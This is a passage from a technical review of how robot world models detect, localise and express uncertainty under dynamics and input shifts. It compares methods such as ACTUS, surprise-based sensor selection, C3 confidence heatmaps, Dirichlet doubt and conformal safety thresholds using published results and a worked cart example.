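The shift score s measures how far the residual points in each of the listed directions, giving less weight to components that are usually noisy. The Fisher information F measures how much information a step provides about each distortion. ACTUS sums s and F over many steps. Its first estimate of δ is the inverse of the summed F, multiplied by the summed s. It then refines this estimate by repeating the calculation at each new value of δ.

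The cart's motor gives a one-dimensional example. Suppose that its strength changes by an unknown fraction g, so that v' = 0.9v + (1 + g)u. Increasing g slightly moves the predicted velocity in proportion to u, so J = u. With a width of 0.05, the information from one step is u²/0.05²:

| Push | Information per step | Standard error of g after 1 step | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No estimate | No estimate |
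| 0.2 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

One step of a strong push gives as much information about the motor as 25 steps of a weak push, and coasting gives none. The standard error is one over the square root of the total information, the smallest that any unbiased estimate can have. ACTUS uses wider error bars because a learned model's errors persist from one step to the next and don't average out as independent noise would.

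### Choosing the name

The estimates in δ have different units, so the largest one doesn't necessarily correspond to the most important change. ACTUS therefore multiplies each estimate by the square root of its average information and names the distortion with the largest result. Suppose it estimates a rotation of 0.10 radians with information 100 and a 0.20 increase in strength with information 9. The scaled values are 1.0 and 0.6, so it names the rotation. The rule picks the change with the clearest effect on the model's predictions, which may not be the one that matters most to the task.

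Two distortions are hard to tell apart if they move the prediction in nearly the same direction, and Li, Yang and colleagues give rotation and shear as an example. A 5-degree rotation turns the command (1, 0) into about (1, 0.09), and a shear that adds 0.09 times each component to the other turns it into exactly (1, 0.09). Telling them apart requires a command in another direction, such as (0, 1), which the rotation turns into about (−0.09, 1) and the shear into (0.09, 1). A robot that moves mostly along one axis therefore collects little evidence about which distortion occurred.

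The cart has the same problem with friction and motor strength. At a steady push of 0.2 and a speed of 2, raising the velocity coefficient by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the next velocity, and so does making the motor 10% stronger. If friction isn't on the list of possible changes, the method will attribute the error to the motor.

### Why the total error is a weak signal

A simpler monitor would add up the squared residuals over all latent components. Li, Yang and colleagues call this sum the residual energy, and it detects small shifts poorly. Suppose a latent has 100 independent components, each with an error whose standard deviation is one unit. The energy averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A shift of three units in one known direction adds 9 to the energy, which is less than one standard deviation. Along that direction alone, the same shift is three standard deviations from zero.

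The energy can even fall when something breaks. A weakened motor moves the robot less, and the model tends to make smaller errors when there is less motion. An alarm triggered only by larger errors would then miss the fault.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested 254 shifts on three simulated tasks: pushing the T-shaped block, moving between two rooms, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They scored how well each method separated shifted runs from normal ones, again with 0.5 as chance. The shift score beat the strongest alternative by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every method was already near its maximum. For the weakest shifts, residual energy scored only 0.44 to 0.60. The scores were within 0.05 of what the theory predicted, so an operator could estimate in advance the smallest shift the method would detect.

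The table shows how often ACTUS named the main change correctly, and how well the planner did once ACTUS corrected its commands:

| Task | Correct names | Success with no shift | Success under shift | With ACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block | 22 of 24 | 87.3% | 65.0% | 86.2% |
| Two rooms | 22 of 24 | 76.0% | 75.2% | Almost nothing to recover |
| Cube | 15 of 16 | 52.0% | 37.8% | 43.2% |

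The naming tests combined two kinds of distortion at a time, so they don't show how well the rule works when four or six occur together. Five methods that instead updated the model or added correction modules during use gained at most 2.3 percentage points. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that, because these methods fit many parameters to a few steps, they may absorb the motor fault into the model's general predictions.

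ACTUS also worked with DINO-WM, the type of model whose ensemble disagreement missed the slippery floor. It raised an alarm for all 113 shifts and for none of the held-out normal runs. These results show that comparing predictions with observations can reveal a change without an ensemble. Because the two experiments test different changes, they don't show whether ACTUS would have recognised the slippery floor.

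### A slipped joint on a real arm

Li, Yang and colleagues then tested a real SO-101 robot arm with world models trained on its own camera images. They turned the base joint 10 degrees away from the position its sensors reported. ACTUS used the wrist camera to estimate a rotation of 10.1 degrees, while the joint readings showed none. Correcting for this rotation reduced the median reaching error from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres, close to the errors of 3.2–5.1 millimetres when the arm repeated the same reach without the fault.

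The arm's normal behaviour also varied between sessions, so the researchers compared each estimate with fault-free runs from the same session. Without such a reference, a shift smaller than the usual variation between sessions can't be detected within one session, however many runs the robot makes.

All these results concern changes in how the robot carries out its commands. For other changes, ACTUS can measure and flag the part of the residual that its listed distortions don't explain, but it can't identify the cause.

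### Which sensor should the robot ignore?

A world model can also compare its sensors with each other. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, gave this ability to DreamerV3, which forms a distribution over its latent from history alone and updates it when an observation arrives. The surprise is the size of that update:

surprise = KL[ q(z | history, observation) ‖ p(z | history) ]

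Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The method first gives the model each sensor's data alone and ranks the sensors by surprise. It then removes them one after another, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the least surprising latent. With seven sensors, this takes at most 14 evaluations, while testing every combination would take 127. During training, the researchers hide random sensors so that missing data isn't surprising in itself.

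The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five sensors failing through noise, glare, jitter or delay. As more sensors failed, the method generally kept the agent's reward higher than three alternatives did, and its results stayed close to those of an exhaustive search. But the score was driving reward, not how often the method removed the right sensors. Good driving is only indirect evidence of correct identification, because an agent can drive well after discarding a healthy but redundant camera. The tests also always left at least one sensor healthy.

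Choosing the least surprising sensors can go wrong when the world has changed and the sensors are fine. If a car starts to slide on ice, the sensors that show the slide will be the most surprising, so they would be left out. An appendix to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes a small test of changes in the world itself, in a survival game that the agent saw through six displays. Removing displays in order of surprise seemed to help when only the colours changed. When harmless-looking creatures became dangerous, which affected several displays at once, relying on a single display tended to work better.

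### A model's own variance against its forecast error

Few experiments measure both stated uncertainty and residuals. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, using a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. They trained a world model only on successful runs. One monitor used the average standard deviation that the model predicted for its next latent, and the other used the model's error in predicting that latent. Each monitor smoothed its values over a run and raised an alarm if the highest exceeded a threshold set from held-out successful runs.

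| Monitor | Successful runs classified correctly | Failed runs classified correctly | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Forecast error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

Ward and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is the more reliable signal, and suggest that a prediction can be right by chance even when the input is unfamiliar. But the test set had only 16 runs, seven successful and nine failed. Each run accounts for 6.25 percentage points, more than the 4.1-point difference between the monitors, so the ranking could easily change with more data.

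In one failed run, the robot was trying to unplug a cable that was already in place. Uncertainty rose sharply while the grippers still held the cable, before the robot dropped it. Uncertainty also rose during harmless attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in the training data. The uncertainty score averages over all latent components, so it couldn't indicate whether the problem was the cable, a gripper or an arm.

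Ward and colleagues also tested the T-shaped block and found that uncertainty was generally higher when they recoloured it or reduced its friction. This seems to contradict Khan and Šiljak's finding that disagreement fell on a slippery floor. However, the two models estimate uncertainty differently. Ward and colleagues also did not compare runs in which the block had moved equally far, so their low-friction runs may have reached less familiar positions.

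### Comparing batches of data

Some methods locate a shift without a world model or any stated uncertainty. They compare a reference batch of data with a recent one. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, consider an attacker who replays yesterday's recording from one sensor. The sensor's values have their usual distribution, so checking each sensor separately reveals nothing. But the replayed values no longer fit what the other sensors report. Their test therefore checks, for each sensor j, whether

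q(xⱼ | all other sensors) = p(xⱼ | all other sensors)

where p is the reference distribution and q is the recent one. They fit a density model to each batch and compare how the log density changes as xⱼ changes. One gradient calculation gives this for every sensor at once.

In simulations with 25 sensors, success depended on how much the other sensors revealed about the attacked one, measured as mutual information. Precision is the share of alarms that named the right sensor, and recall is the share of attacks that the method both detected and located:

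| Mutual information | Precision | Recall | Recall when checking sensors separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Attacks are much harder to locate in real data that drift over time. A version that allowed for drift located 96% of attacks in shuffled household energy readings, but about 1% when the readings were in their true order, because the attacks were hidden among natural changes.

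Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Shift Localization Network*, trained a network on 1,350 datasets, most of them real, with artificial shifts. The network can then identify which features have shifted in new datasets without retraining. Its average score on a measure combining precision and recall was 0.894, similar to that of the best earlier method, and it ran about 36 times faster. It assumes that only some features have shifted, since otherwise no unchanged features would remain for comparison.

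These tests can flag too many variables when applied to a dynamical system. Suppose that each row of data contains the cart's current state, its push and its next state. New friction changes how the next velocity depends on the current one, but it also changes how the current velocity would be inferred from the next one. A test that conditions each variable on all the others could therefore flag both velocities. A world model avoids this problem because it predicts each next value only from its causes.

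Even then, a hidden common cause can make prediction errors point to the wrong variable. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) shows that a variable's distribution given its causes can change even when its own mechanism hasn't. Suppose an operator pushes the cart harder when it carries a heavy load, and the load isn't part of the state. The model learns to associate strong pushes with a heavy cart. If a new operator ignores the load, the model's velocity predictions will be wrong, even though the physical rule for velocity hasn't changed.

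### Early warning or reliable attribution

Small changes take time to identify because their residuals look like noise. If the cart's velocity coefficient drops to 0.85 and a controller holds the speed at 1, friction adds 0.05 to each error, which equals the noise's standard deviation. A one-step test with the 1% threshold would flag only about 6% of steps. Averaging the residuals over 16 steps reduces the noise to a quarter, so the average normalised residual would typically be four standard errors from zero.

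Kulinski and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing how many recent samples their test used. On a grid of sensors with three under attack, the test with a 200-sample window raised its first alarm after about 80 samples and located 53% of the attacked sensors. With a 600-sample window, it took about 130 samples but located 80%. The longer window also gave a slightly larger share of false alarms.

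When Li, Yang and colleagues delayed ACTUS's correction by three blocks of commands, success on the cube task fell from 43.2% to 41.0%. But correcting from the start, without waiting for an alarm, lowered success by 7.5 percentage points in runs with no fault, because the method reacted to shifts that weren't there. Most of these experiments pooled data from 50 runs with the same fault, so the alarm often came after a single block. A robot working alone needed up to 16 episodes to reach 86% of the possible improvement.

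A planner could slow down as soon as a width grows, since extra caution is easy to reverse, but wait for the residuals before it disables a sensor or corrects a motor. If the widths don't grow, as on the slippery floor, the planner has no warning before the first bad prediction.

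## Which training and design choices make the widths informative?

A planner gets a warning before the first bad prediction only if the widths respond to the shift. A fix can correct the widths' overall size, make them respond to a shift, or make them grow for the variables that the shift changes, and it may do one without the others. For example, rescaling RWM-U's ensemble disagreement at each horizon brought the widths closer to the errors, and so did letting each ensemble member follow its own predictions, but Singh tested both fixes only on a familiar gait.

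### Training a video model to state its confidence

In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) present C3, a method for models that generate video of a robot from a starting frame and a sequence of actions. Such a model first generates a compressed latent video, which a decoder turns into images. C3 adds a second network that outputs a confidence q for every element of the latent video. This is the probability that the element is accurate, meaning that its error is at most some tolerance ε:

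y = 1 if |x̂ − x*| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here x̂ is the predicted value and x* is the true value. In the most flexible version, the tolerance ε is an input, so a user can ask for the confidence at any ε.

C3 uses proper scoring rules as training losses, whereas the interval score described earlier uses one to check a finished model. One of C3's losses is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the element is accurate and 0 otherwise. If elements of a certain kind are accurate 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a confidence of 0.5 and 0.30 for a confidence of 1. Lower is better, so the network does best by learning the true frequency. C3 then displays the confidences as a heatmap over each frame.

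Mei and colleagues measured calibration error on 83 held-out runs from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. They grouped elements with similar confidence and compared the confidence in each group with the share of elements that were accurate. The average gap was 0.073, or about 7 percentage points, and the largest in any group was 0.174.

They also filmed a real WidowX robot arm in a toy kitchen under five kinds of unfamiliar condition, with ten runs of each:

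- new objects in the background
- coloured lighting
- extra clutter
- new target objects, or familiar ones in new arrangements
- light items, such as a towel, attached to the gripper

Over these 50 runs, the average calibration error was 0.0998 and the largest gap was 0.171. Mei and colleagues describe this as a very small drop in calibration from familiar conditions. This is better than Gustafsson and colleagues found for standard methods on shifted images, where coverage usually fell well below its target. But Mei and colleagues mostly changed the robot's surroundings or appearance, and they chose attachments that did not noticeably alter how the arm moved. The test therefore supports C3 under input shift but provides almost no evidence about dynamics shift.

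A low calibration error doesn't show that confidence is higher where predictions are more accurate. If 90% of elements were accurate within some tolerance, a network that gave every element a confidence of 0.9 would have zero calibration error. Most elements in these videos have small errors, so the still background can dominate the average.

The evidence for localisation is mainly a set of example heatmaps. In one video, the model generates a green object that isn't really in the robot's gripper, and the heatmap marks that area as uncertain. In other videos, the heatmap marks a carrot that appears from nowhere, the area hidden behind the arm, and surfaces that the model has recoloured under strange lighting. Each example is persuasive, but the examples don't show how often the heatmap marks accurate areas as uncertain or misses false ones.

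Correlations between confidence and error are weaker evidence than the pictures suggest. On Bridge, another collection of robot recordings, the correlation was −0.373 for a version with one fixed tolerance and −0.172 for the flexible version. On DROID it was −0.149. The correlations should be negative, because confidence should fall as error rises, but these figures don't separate differences between regions of one frame from differences between frames or videos. In a separate comparison, the spread among repeated generations of the same video had a correlation of 0.42 with error, while C3's confidence had a correlation of −0.36. C3 takes much less computation to run, but its training didn't make it better than the spread at ranking errors.

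Even a perfect heatmap would locate uncertainty in an image region, not in a state variable. If a camera filmed the cart on its sticky track, the uncertain pixels would lie around the cart's edges, where the predicted and real positions differ. A weak motor or an unseen push would make the same pixels uncertain. Velocity has no image region, and a hot battery may not change any pixel. A heatmap could show which of two carts the model is uncertain about, but not whether it is uncertain about that cart's speed or its position.

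Regions also differ in how uncertain they normally are. In an earlier version of the paper, Mei and colleagues associate high uncertainty with the robot's interactions with its surroundings. The gripper may therefore appear bright on a heatmap even without a shift. To find out whether a shift caused the brightness, a tester would have to compare the same region in matched runs with and without the shift.

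### Counting the evidence behind a prediction

The Lucid World Model from Wen and colleagues produces the doubt measure that recognised the new room in their maze when latent ensembles often did not. It applies to world models whose latent state is a set of categorical variables. For each variable, the model outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes, and these amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. With S as the total evidence and W as a fixed weight for prior ignorance, the predicted probabilities and the doubt u are

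pₖ = (eₖ + W/K) / (W + S)

u = W / (W + S)

Suppose a variable has three classes, W = 2, and the evidence is 6, 2 and 0. Then the total evidence S is 8, the predicted probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07, and the doubt is 2/10 = 0.20. A total evidence of 198 can give the same three probabilities with a doubt of 0.01. The entropy is the same in both cases, so it can't measure how much experience supports the prediction.

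The usual training loss also can't set S, because it depends only on the predicted probabilities. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero. The prediction loss counteracts this pull only for combinations of state and action that occur in the training data, so doubt should stay high elsewhere. If the model were a simple table, S for each combination would equal the number of times it had occurred. A neural network can only approximate this count because it shares its parameters between combinations.

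Wen and colleagues compared doubt with 17 other uncertainty measures on four world models, using 11 of the measures in each of two tests. One test scored recognition of the new room after the model had seen it. The other replaced the actions in an imagined rollout with random ones and measured how much each uncertainty estimate grew. Doubt grew by a factor of 1.15 to 5.62, more than every alternative in all 16 combinations of model and task. The margin was sometimes small, and in the weakest case the best alternative grew by a factor of 1.14.

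The model's uncertainty also contained information beyond the number of steps ahead. Wen and colleagues ranked imagined steps by uncertainty and discarded the most uncertain fifth. Across all depths of the rollout, discarding the latest steps worked as well. When they compared only steps at the same depth, discarding by uncertainty still reduced the remaining error by up to 23%, whereas the step count did not help.

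These tests show that doubt responds to unfamiliar inputs. A change in friction is harder to detect, because doubt estimates how often a combination of state and action appeared in training, not whether its outcome has changed. If the training records contain many steps of the cart coasting at v = 1, S is high and doubt is low at that speed, even on the sticky track. A model with memory could do better if its latent state preserved the sudden slowdown, since that sequence never occurred in training. Wen and colleagues tested new rooms, repainted walls, nightfall and random actions, but not altered physics.

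A contradictory observation doesn't directly raise doubt either, because the model adds the observation's evidence to the prediction's. Suppose the prediction has evidence of 6, 2 and 0 for three classes, and the observation adds 0, 0 and 4, supporting the class that seemed least likely. Total evidence rises from 8 to 12, and doubt falls from 0.20 to 0.14. This is reasonable if doubt measures how much evidence the model now has about its current state, but it means that a failed prediction increases the residual without increasing the doubt.

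The model's uncertainty can also rise when the rules have not changed. It rose well above its alarm threshold in a room with repainted walls, though no wall had moved. The repainting was an input shift, so a warning about unreliable images may have been correct. But an agent that only needs to know where it can walk would turn back because of a harmless change.

Averaging doubt over the categorical variables also hides which variables are in doubt. DreamerV3 has 32 such variables. If one has a doubt of 0.90 and the others have 0.05, the average is 0.077, the same as if all 32 had a doubt of 0.077. Keeping the separate values would avoid this loss, but a tester would still need a probe to connect them to physical quantities. One of the four models, EMERALD, divides its latent state into a grid of 4 by 4 cells, so its separate doubts might at least show which part of the image is in doubt.

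### Widths that grow with the forecast distance

Another approach trains the widths to increase with the number of steps ahead. In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) train an ensemble to predict video frames at randomly chosen horizons, using a loss that encourages the predicted variance to grow with the horizon. This makes sense because the videos have no action labels, and the unknown actions add possible futures at every step. After further training on control tasks, the model outperformed earlier methods on three standard sets of robot tasks.

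Widths that grow with the horizon don't necessarily respond to a shift. If each variable's width followed a fixed schedule that was the same on the normal and sticky tracks, the widening ratio would be 1 for every variable at every horizon, even though the widths grew as they were trained to.

On the sticky track, the cart's velocity error eventually shrank while its position error kept growing, so a rule that made both widths grow at every step would suit position but not velocity. Wan and colleagues' loss encourages widths to grow but doesn't impose the same growth curve on every input, so their model's widths might still respond to a shift. Better performance on control tasks doesn't show that they do, because an agent can benefit from trusting distant predictions less in every situation.

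### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses errors or uncertainties from held-out data to choose an interval or threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use it to decide when a robot should stop relying on a latent world model. They estimate uncertainty at each imagined step as a single number, the disagreement among an ensemble that predicts the next latent.

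Suppose there are 99 held-out familiar runs. For each run, the method finds the uncertainty level that only 5% of its steps exceed. It uses the 95th smallest of these 99 values as the threshold. If a new run comes from the same source as the held-out ones, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps will stay at or below the threshold. The safety filter treats any imagined step above the threshold as a possible failure and overrides actions that would lead to such a step.

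The filter improved safety in simulation. In a task where a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, 41% of runs failed without a filter. A filter that recognised only known kinds of failure reduced this to 30%, and adding the uncertainty threshold reduced it to 20%. The share of runs that ended without success or failure rose from 1% to 8%. On a simpler navigation task, where the true safe region was known, the calibrated threshold had an average accuracy of 0.94 over safe and unsafe states. Moving the threshold by 0.3 lowered the accuracy to 0.71 in one direction and 0.90 in the other.

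The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs but not missed alarms on unfamiliar ones, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. An uncertainty estimate that always equalled 0.1 would satisfy it, because the threshold would be 0.1 and no step would exceed it. The threshold can therefore be no better than the uncertainty estimate it is applied to. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, a threshold set for 5% false alarms flagged only 2% of the runs on the slippery floor.

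The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that swapping the new run with any held-out run would not change the probabilities. A shift breaks this condition, so the guarantee does not apply in the situation the alarm is meant to detect. Seo and colleagues assume no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation.

For input shift, a correction exists. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested a DINO-WM model on 192 one-step predictions from 15 runs of a real robot arm. They resampled these predictions so that calibration used mostly small movements and testing used mostly large ones, where the model makes larger errors. As the difference grew, coverage of the ordinary 90% intervals fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0%. They restored it by giving each calibration example x the weight

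w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common the input is in the calibration data and q(x) is how common it is in use. A classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of inputs can estimate this ratio without seeing any outcomes. With estimated weights, coverage under the strongest shift was 90.9%. The cost is that a few examples dominate: the 500 calibration examples were worth only about 73 equally weighted ones.

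The cart shows why reweighting works for input shift but not for a change in friction. Suppose 90% of the calibration steps are slow, with errors of 0.05, and 10% are fast, with errors of 0.20. An interval of ±0.05 covers 90% of them. If half of the steps in use are fast, coverage drops to 50%. Reweighting gives each fast step a weight of 5 and each slow step a weight of 0.56, which widens the interval to ±0.20 and restores coverage. But if the cart coasts at v = 1 on the sticky track, its input is as common as before, so the weight is 1 and the interval stays the same, even though the prediction is wrong by 0.20. Mittal and Gupta therefore list, as a condition of their guarantee, that the dynamics are the same in calibration and use.

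*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) considers a car that has to drive on ice using a model tuned for normal driving. If a camera can recognise the ice, calibration can use errors recorded on icy roads. This could make the widths respond to a visible dynamics shift, but it needs data from ice and can't help with a worn tyre that looks normal.

Another option is to adjust each interval after every observation, as in the adaptive conformal methods that Mittal and Gupta mention for drifting data. If each of the cart's variables had its own adaptive interval, repeated misses on velocity would widen the velocity interval and leave the temperature interval unchanged. The widening would start only after the first bad predictions, so the intervals would act as a running summary of the residuals. None of the conformal experiments above tested this, because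 each used one uncertainty or one error for the whole latent.

### Inferring the hidden condition from recent history

A world model can instead estimate the changed condition and use the estimate in its predictions. Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, applies the same idea to a walking controller. It trains the controller in simulation under varied friction, loads and other conditions. A second network learns to infer a summary of those conditions from recent states and actions, so the robot can adjust within moments when the ground changes.

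Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, apply it to a simulated robot arm that carries a cube of unknown weight. One network reads 12 recent states, about a quarter of a second, together with the torques between them, and condenses them into four numbers, the context. Another predicts motion from the standard equation for a rigid robot:

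H q̈ + c + g = τ

H is the robot's inertia, q̈ its joint accelerations, c the forces that depend on velocity, g gravity, and τ the motor torques. The context changes the inertia and the potential energy, and the model derives c and g from them. A heavier cube therefore changes H, c and g in a physically consistent way.

Training used cubes of 0.1 to 2 kilograms, and the test increased the weight from 0.1 to 4 kilograms during a run. The table shows the average displacement between the predicted and the real cube, whose sides are 4.8 centimetres long:

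| Model | Error at familiar weights | Error at unfamiliar weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' model | 4.93 cm | 6.76 cm | 1.4 |
| Robotic World Model | 7.45 cm | 11.15 cm | 1.5 |
| CaDM | 6.06 cm | 11.40 cm | 1.9 |
| CaDeLaC | 8.75 cm | 21.41 cm | 2.4 |
| Neural-Fly | 8.05 cm | 22.27 cm | 2.8 |
| DeLaN | 6.96 cm | 25.78 cm | 3.7 |

DeLaN uses the same physical equation without a context, and its error grew the most. The right amount of widening depends on the model. Based on the ratios, a calibrated width for the cube's position should grow by a factor of about 1.4 in one model and 3.7 in another, although both are tested on the same cubes.

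Better predictions reduce the need for wide uncertainty, but they don't make the uncertainty informative. Lee and colleagues' encoder outputs a mean and a variance for the context, but the model uses only the mean at prediction time, so it produces one trajectory without a width.

Keeping the variance could localise uncertainty almost automatically. Suppose that the cart's friction differs from track to track and that the model estimates the velocity coefficient with a standard deviation s. With ordinary noise of 0.05, the right width for v' is

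√(v²s² + 0.05²)

If a controller holds the cart at v = 1 and the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.058 across tracks, each step on a new track makes the estimate more precise:

| Steps observed on the new track | s | Width of v' | Widths of p' and c' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 0.014 | 0.052 | 0.050 |

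Only the velocity prediction starts wider, because only velocity's rule uses the coefficient, and it narrows as evidence arrives. A neural network could do the same by drawing several contexts from its estimated distribution, predicting the next state with each, and measuring how much the predictions for each variable vary. A heavier load would correctly widen the predictions for many joints at once, since inertia and gravity affect them all.

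This proposal depends on a well-calibrated context variance. Lee and colleagues trained theirs to help prediction while staying close to a standard Gaussian, not to match the remaining uncertainty about the cube's weight. Their variance might be too small, as RWM-U's learned variance was, or change little as evidence comes in.

DINO-WM's failure on the slippery floor showed that reading history isn't enough on its own. When friction varies during training, a model that ignores it makes larger errors, so training pushes the model to use the history.

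### What never varied in training

The strongest objection to these repairs is that a model learns to represent only what made a difference in training. Khan and Šiljak argue that a model can learn to predict motion without identifying the rules behind it, and that nobody notices until the rules change. Since their predictor ignored the block's motion, it had no hidden uncertainty for a better measure to extract. They reject the reply that their training data were too narrow, because people rely on these warnings precisely when a model trained in one world has to act in another.

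Varied training shifts this limit but doesn't remove it. Suppose the cart's model was trained on velocity coefficients from 0.7 to 0.9 and is then run on a track where the coefficient is 0.5. If it has learned to rule out coefficients below 0.7, it will become confident that the coefficient is 0.7. At v = 1 it will then predict 0.70 instead of 0.50, with a width of about 0.05.

The model can also learn that conditions never change during a run. Suppose it averages the evidence from its last 12 steps, and the coefficient drops from 0.9 to 0.7 while a controller holds the cart at v = 1. Three steps later, nine of the 12 steps still come from the old track, so the estimate is 0.85 and the next velocity prediction is wrong by 0.15. The width will be narrow unless training included such changes. Lee and colleagues kept the weight constant within each training run, yet their model followed a gradual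 increase in weight well. They don't report whether the model could detect when it was lagging.

One response is to build in physics that holds beyond the training range, as they did. But built-in physics covers only the effects in the equation. Their equation has no friction term, so the model would have to represent a sticky joint as a change in inertia or potential energy, and it might become confident about the wrong cause.

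Another approach is to train an agent on a distribution over world models, as in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025). The agent uses its history to perform well across these models, so it can adapt as it learns which one fits instead of avoiding everything uncertain. This helps if at least one of the models resembles the changed world. If the floor's friction has changed but every model represents it as normal, the models' agreement is no more reliable than that of any other ensemble.

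A system can also fall back on its residuals, which don't require the model to have represented the change in advance. However, *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a large residual can come from incomplete learning or from a change in hidden conditions, and that treating these alike can distort the model's updates or make it reject useful data. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a robot can't tell whether it has misjudged its location or its mechanics have changed. It proposes active perception, which means choosing actions that help distinguish the explanations. For the cart, a strong push followed by coasting would help distinguish a weak motor from new friction.

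No test published up to December 2026 appears to have measured whether a history-conditioned world model's widths grow on the variables that a dynamics shift changes. Beddow and colleagues' crane model comes closest. It combined varied training, a history input and a width for every state variable, but its published accuracy results cover the estimates of motor strength, not the widths.
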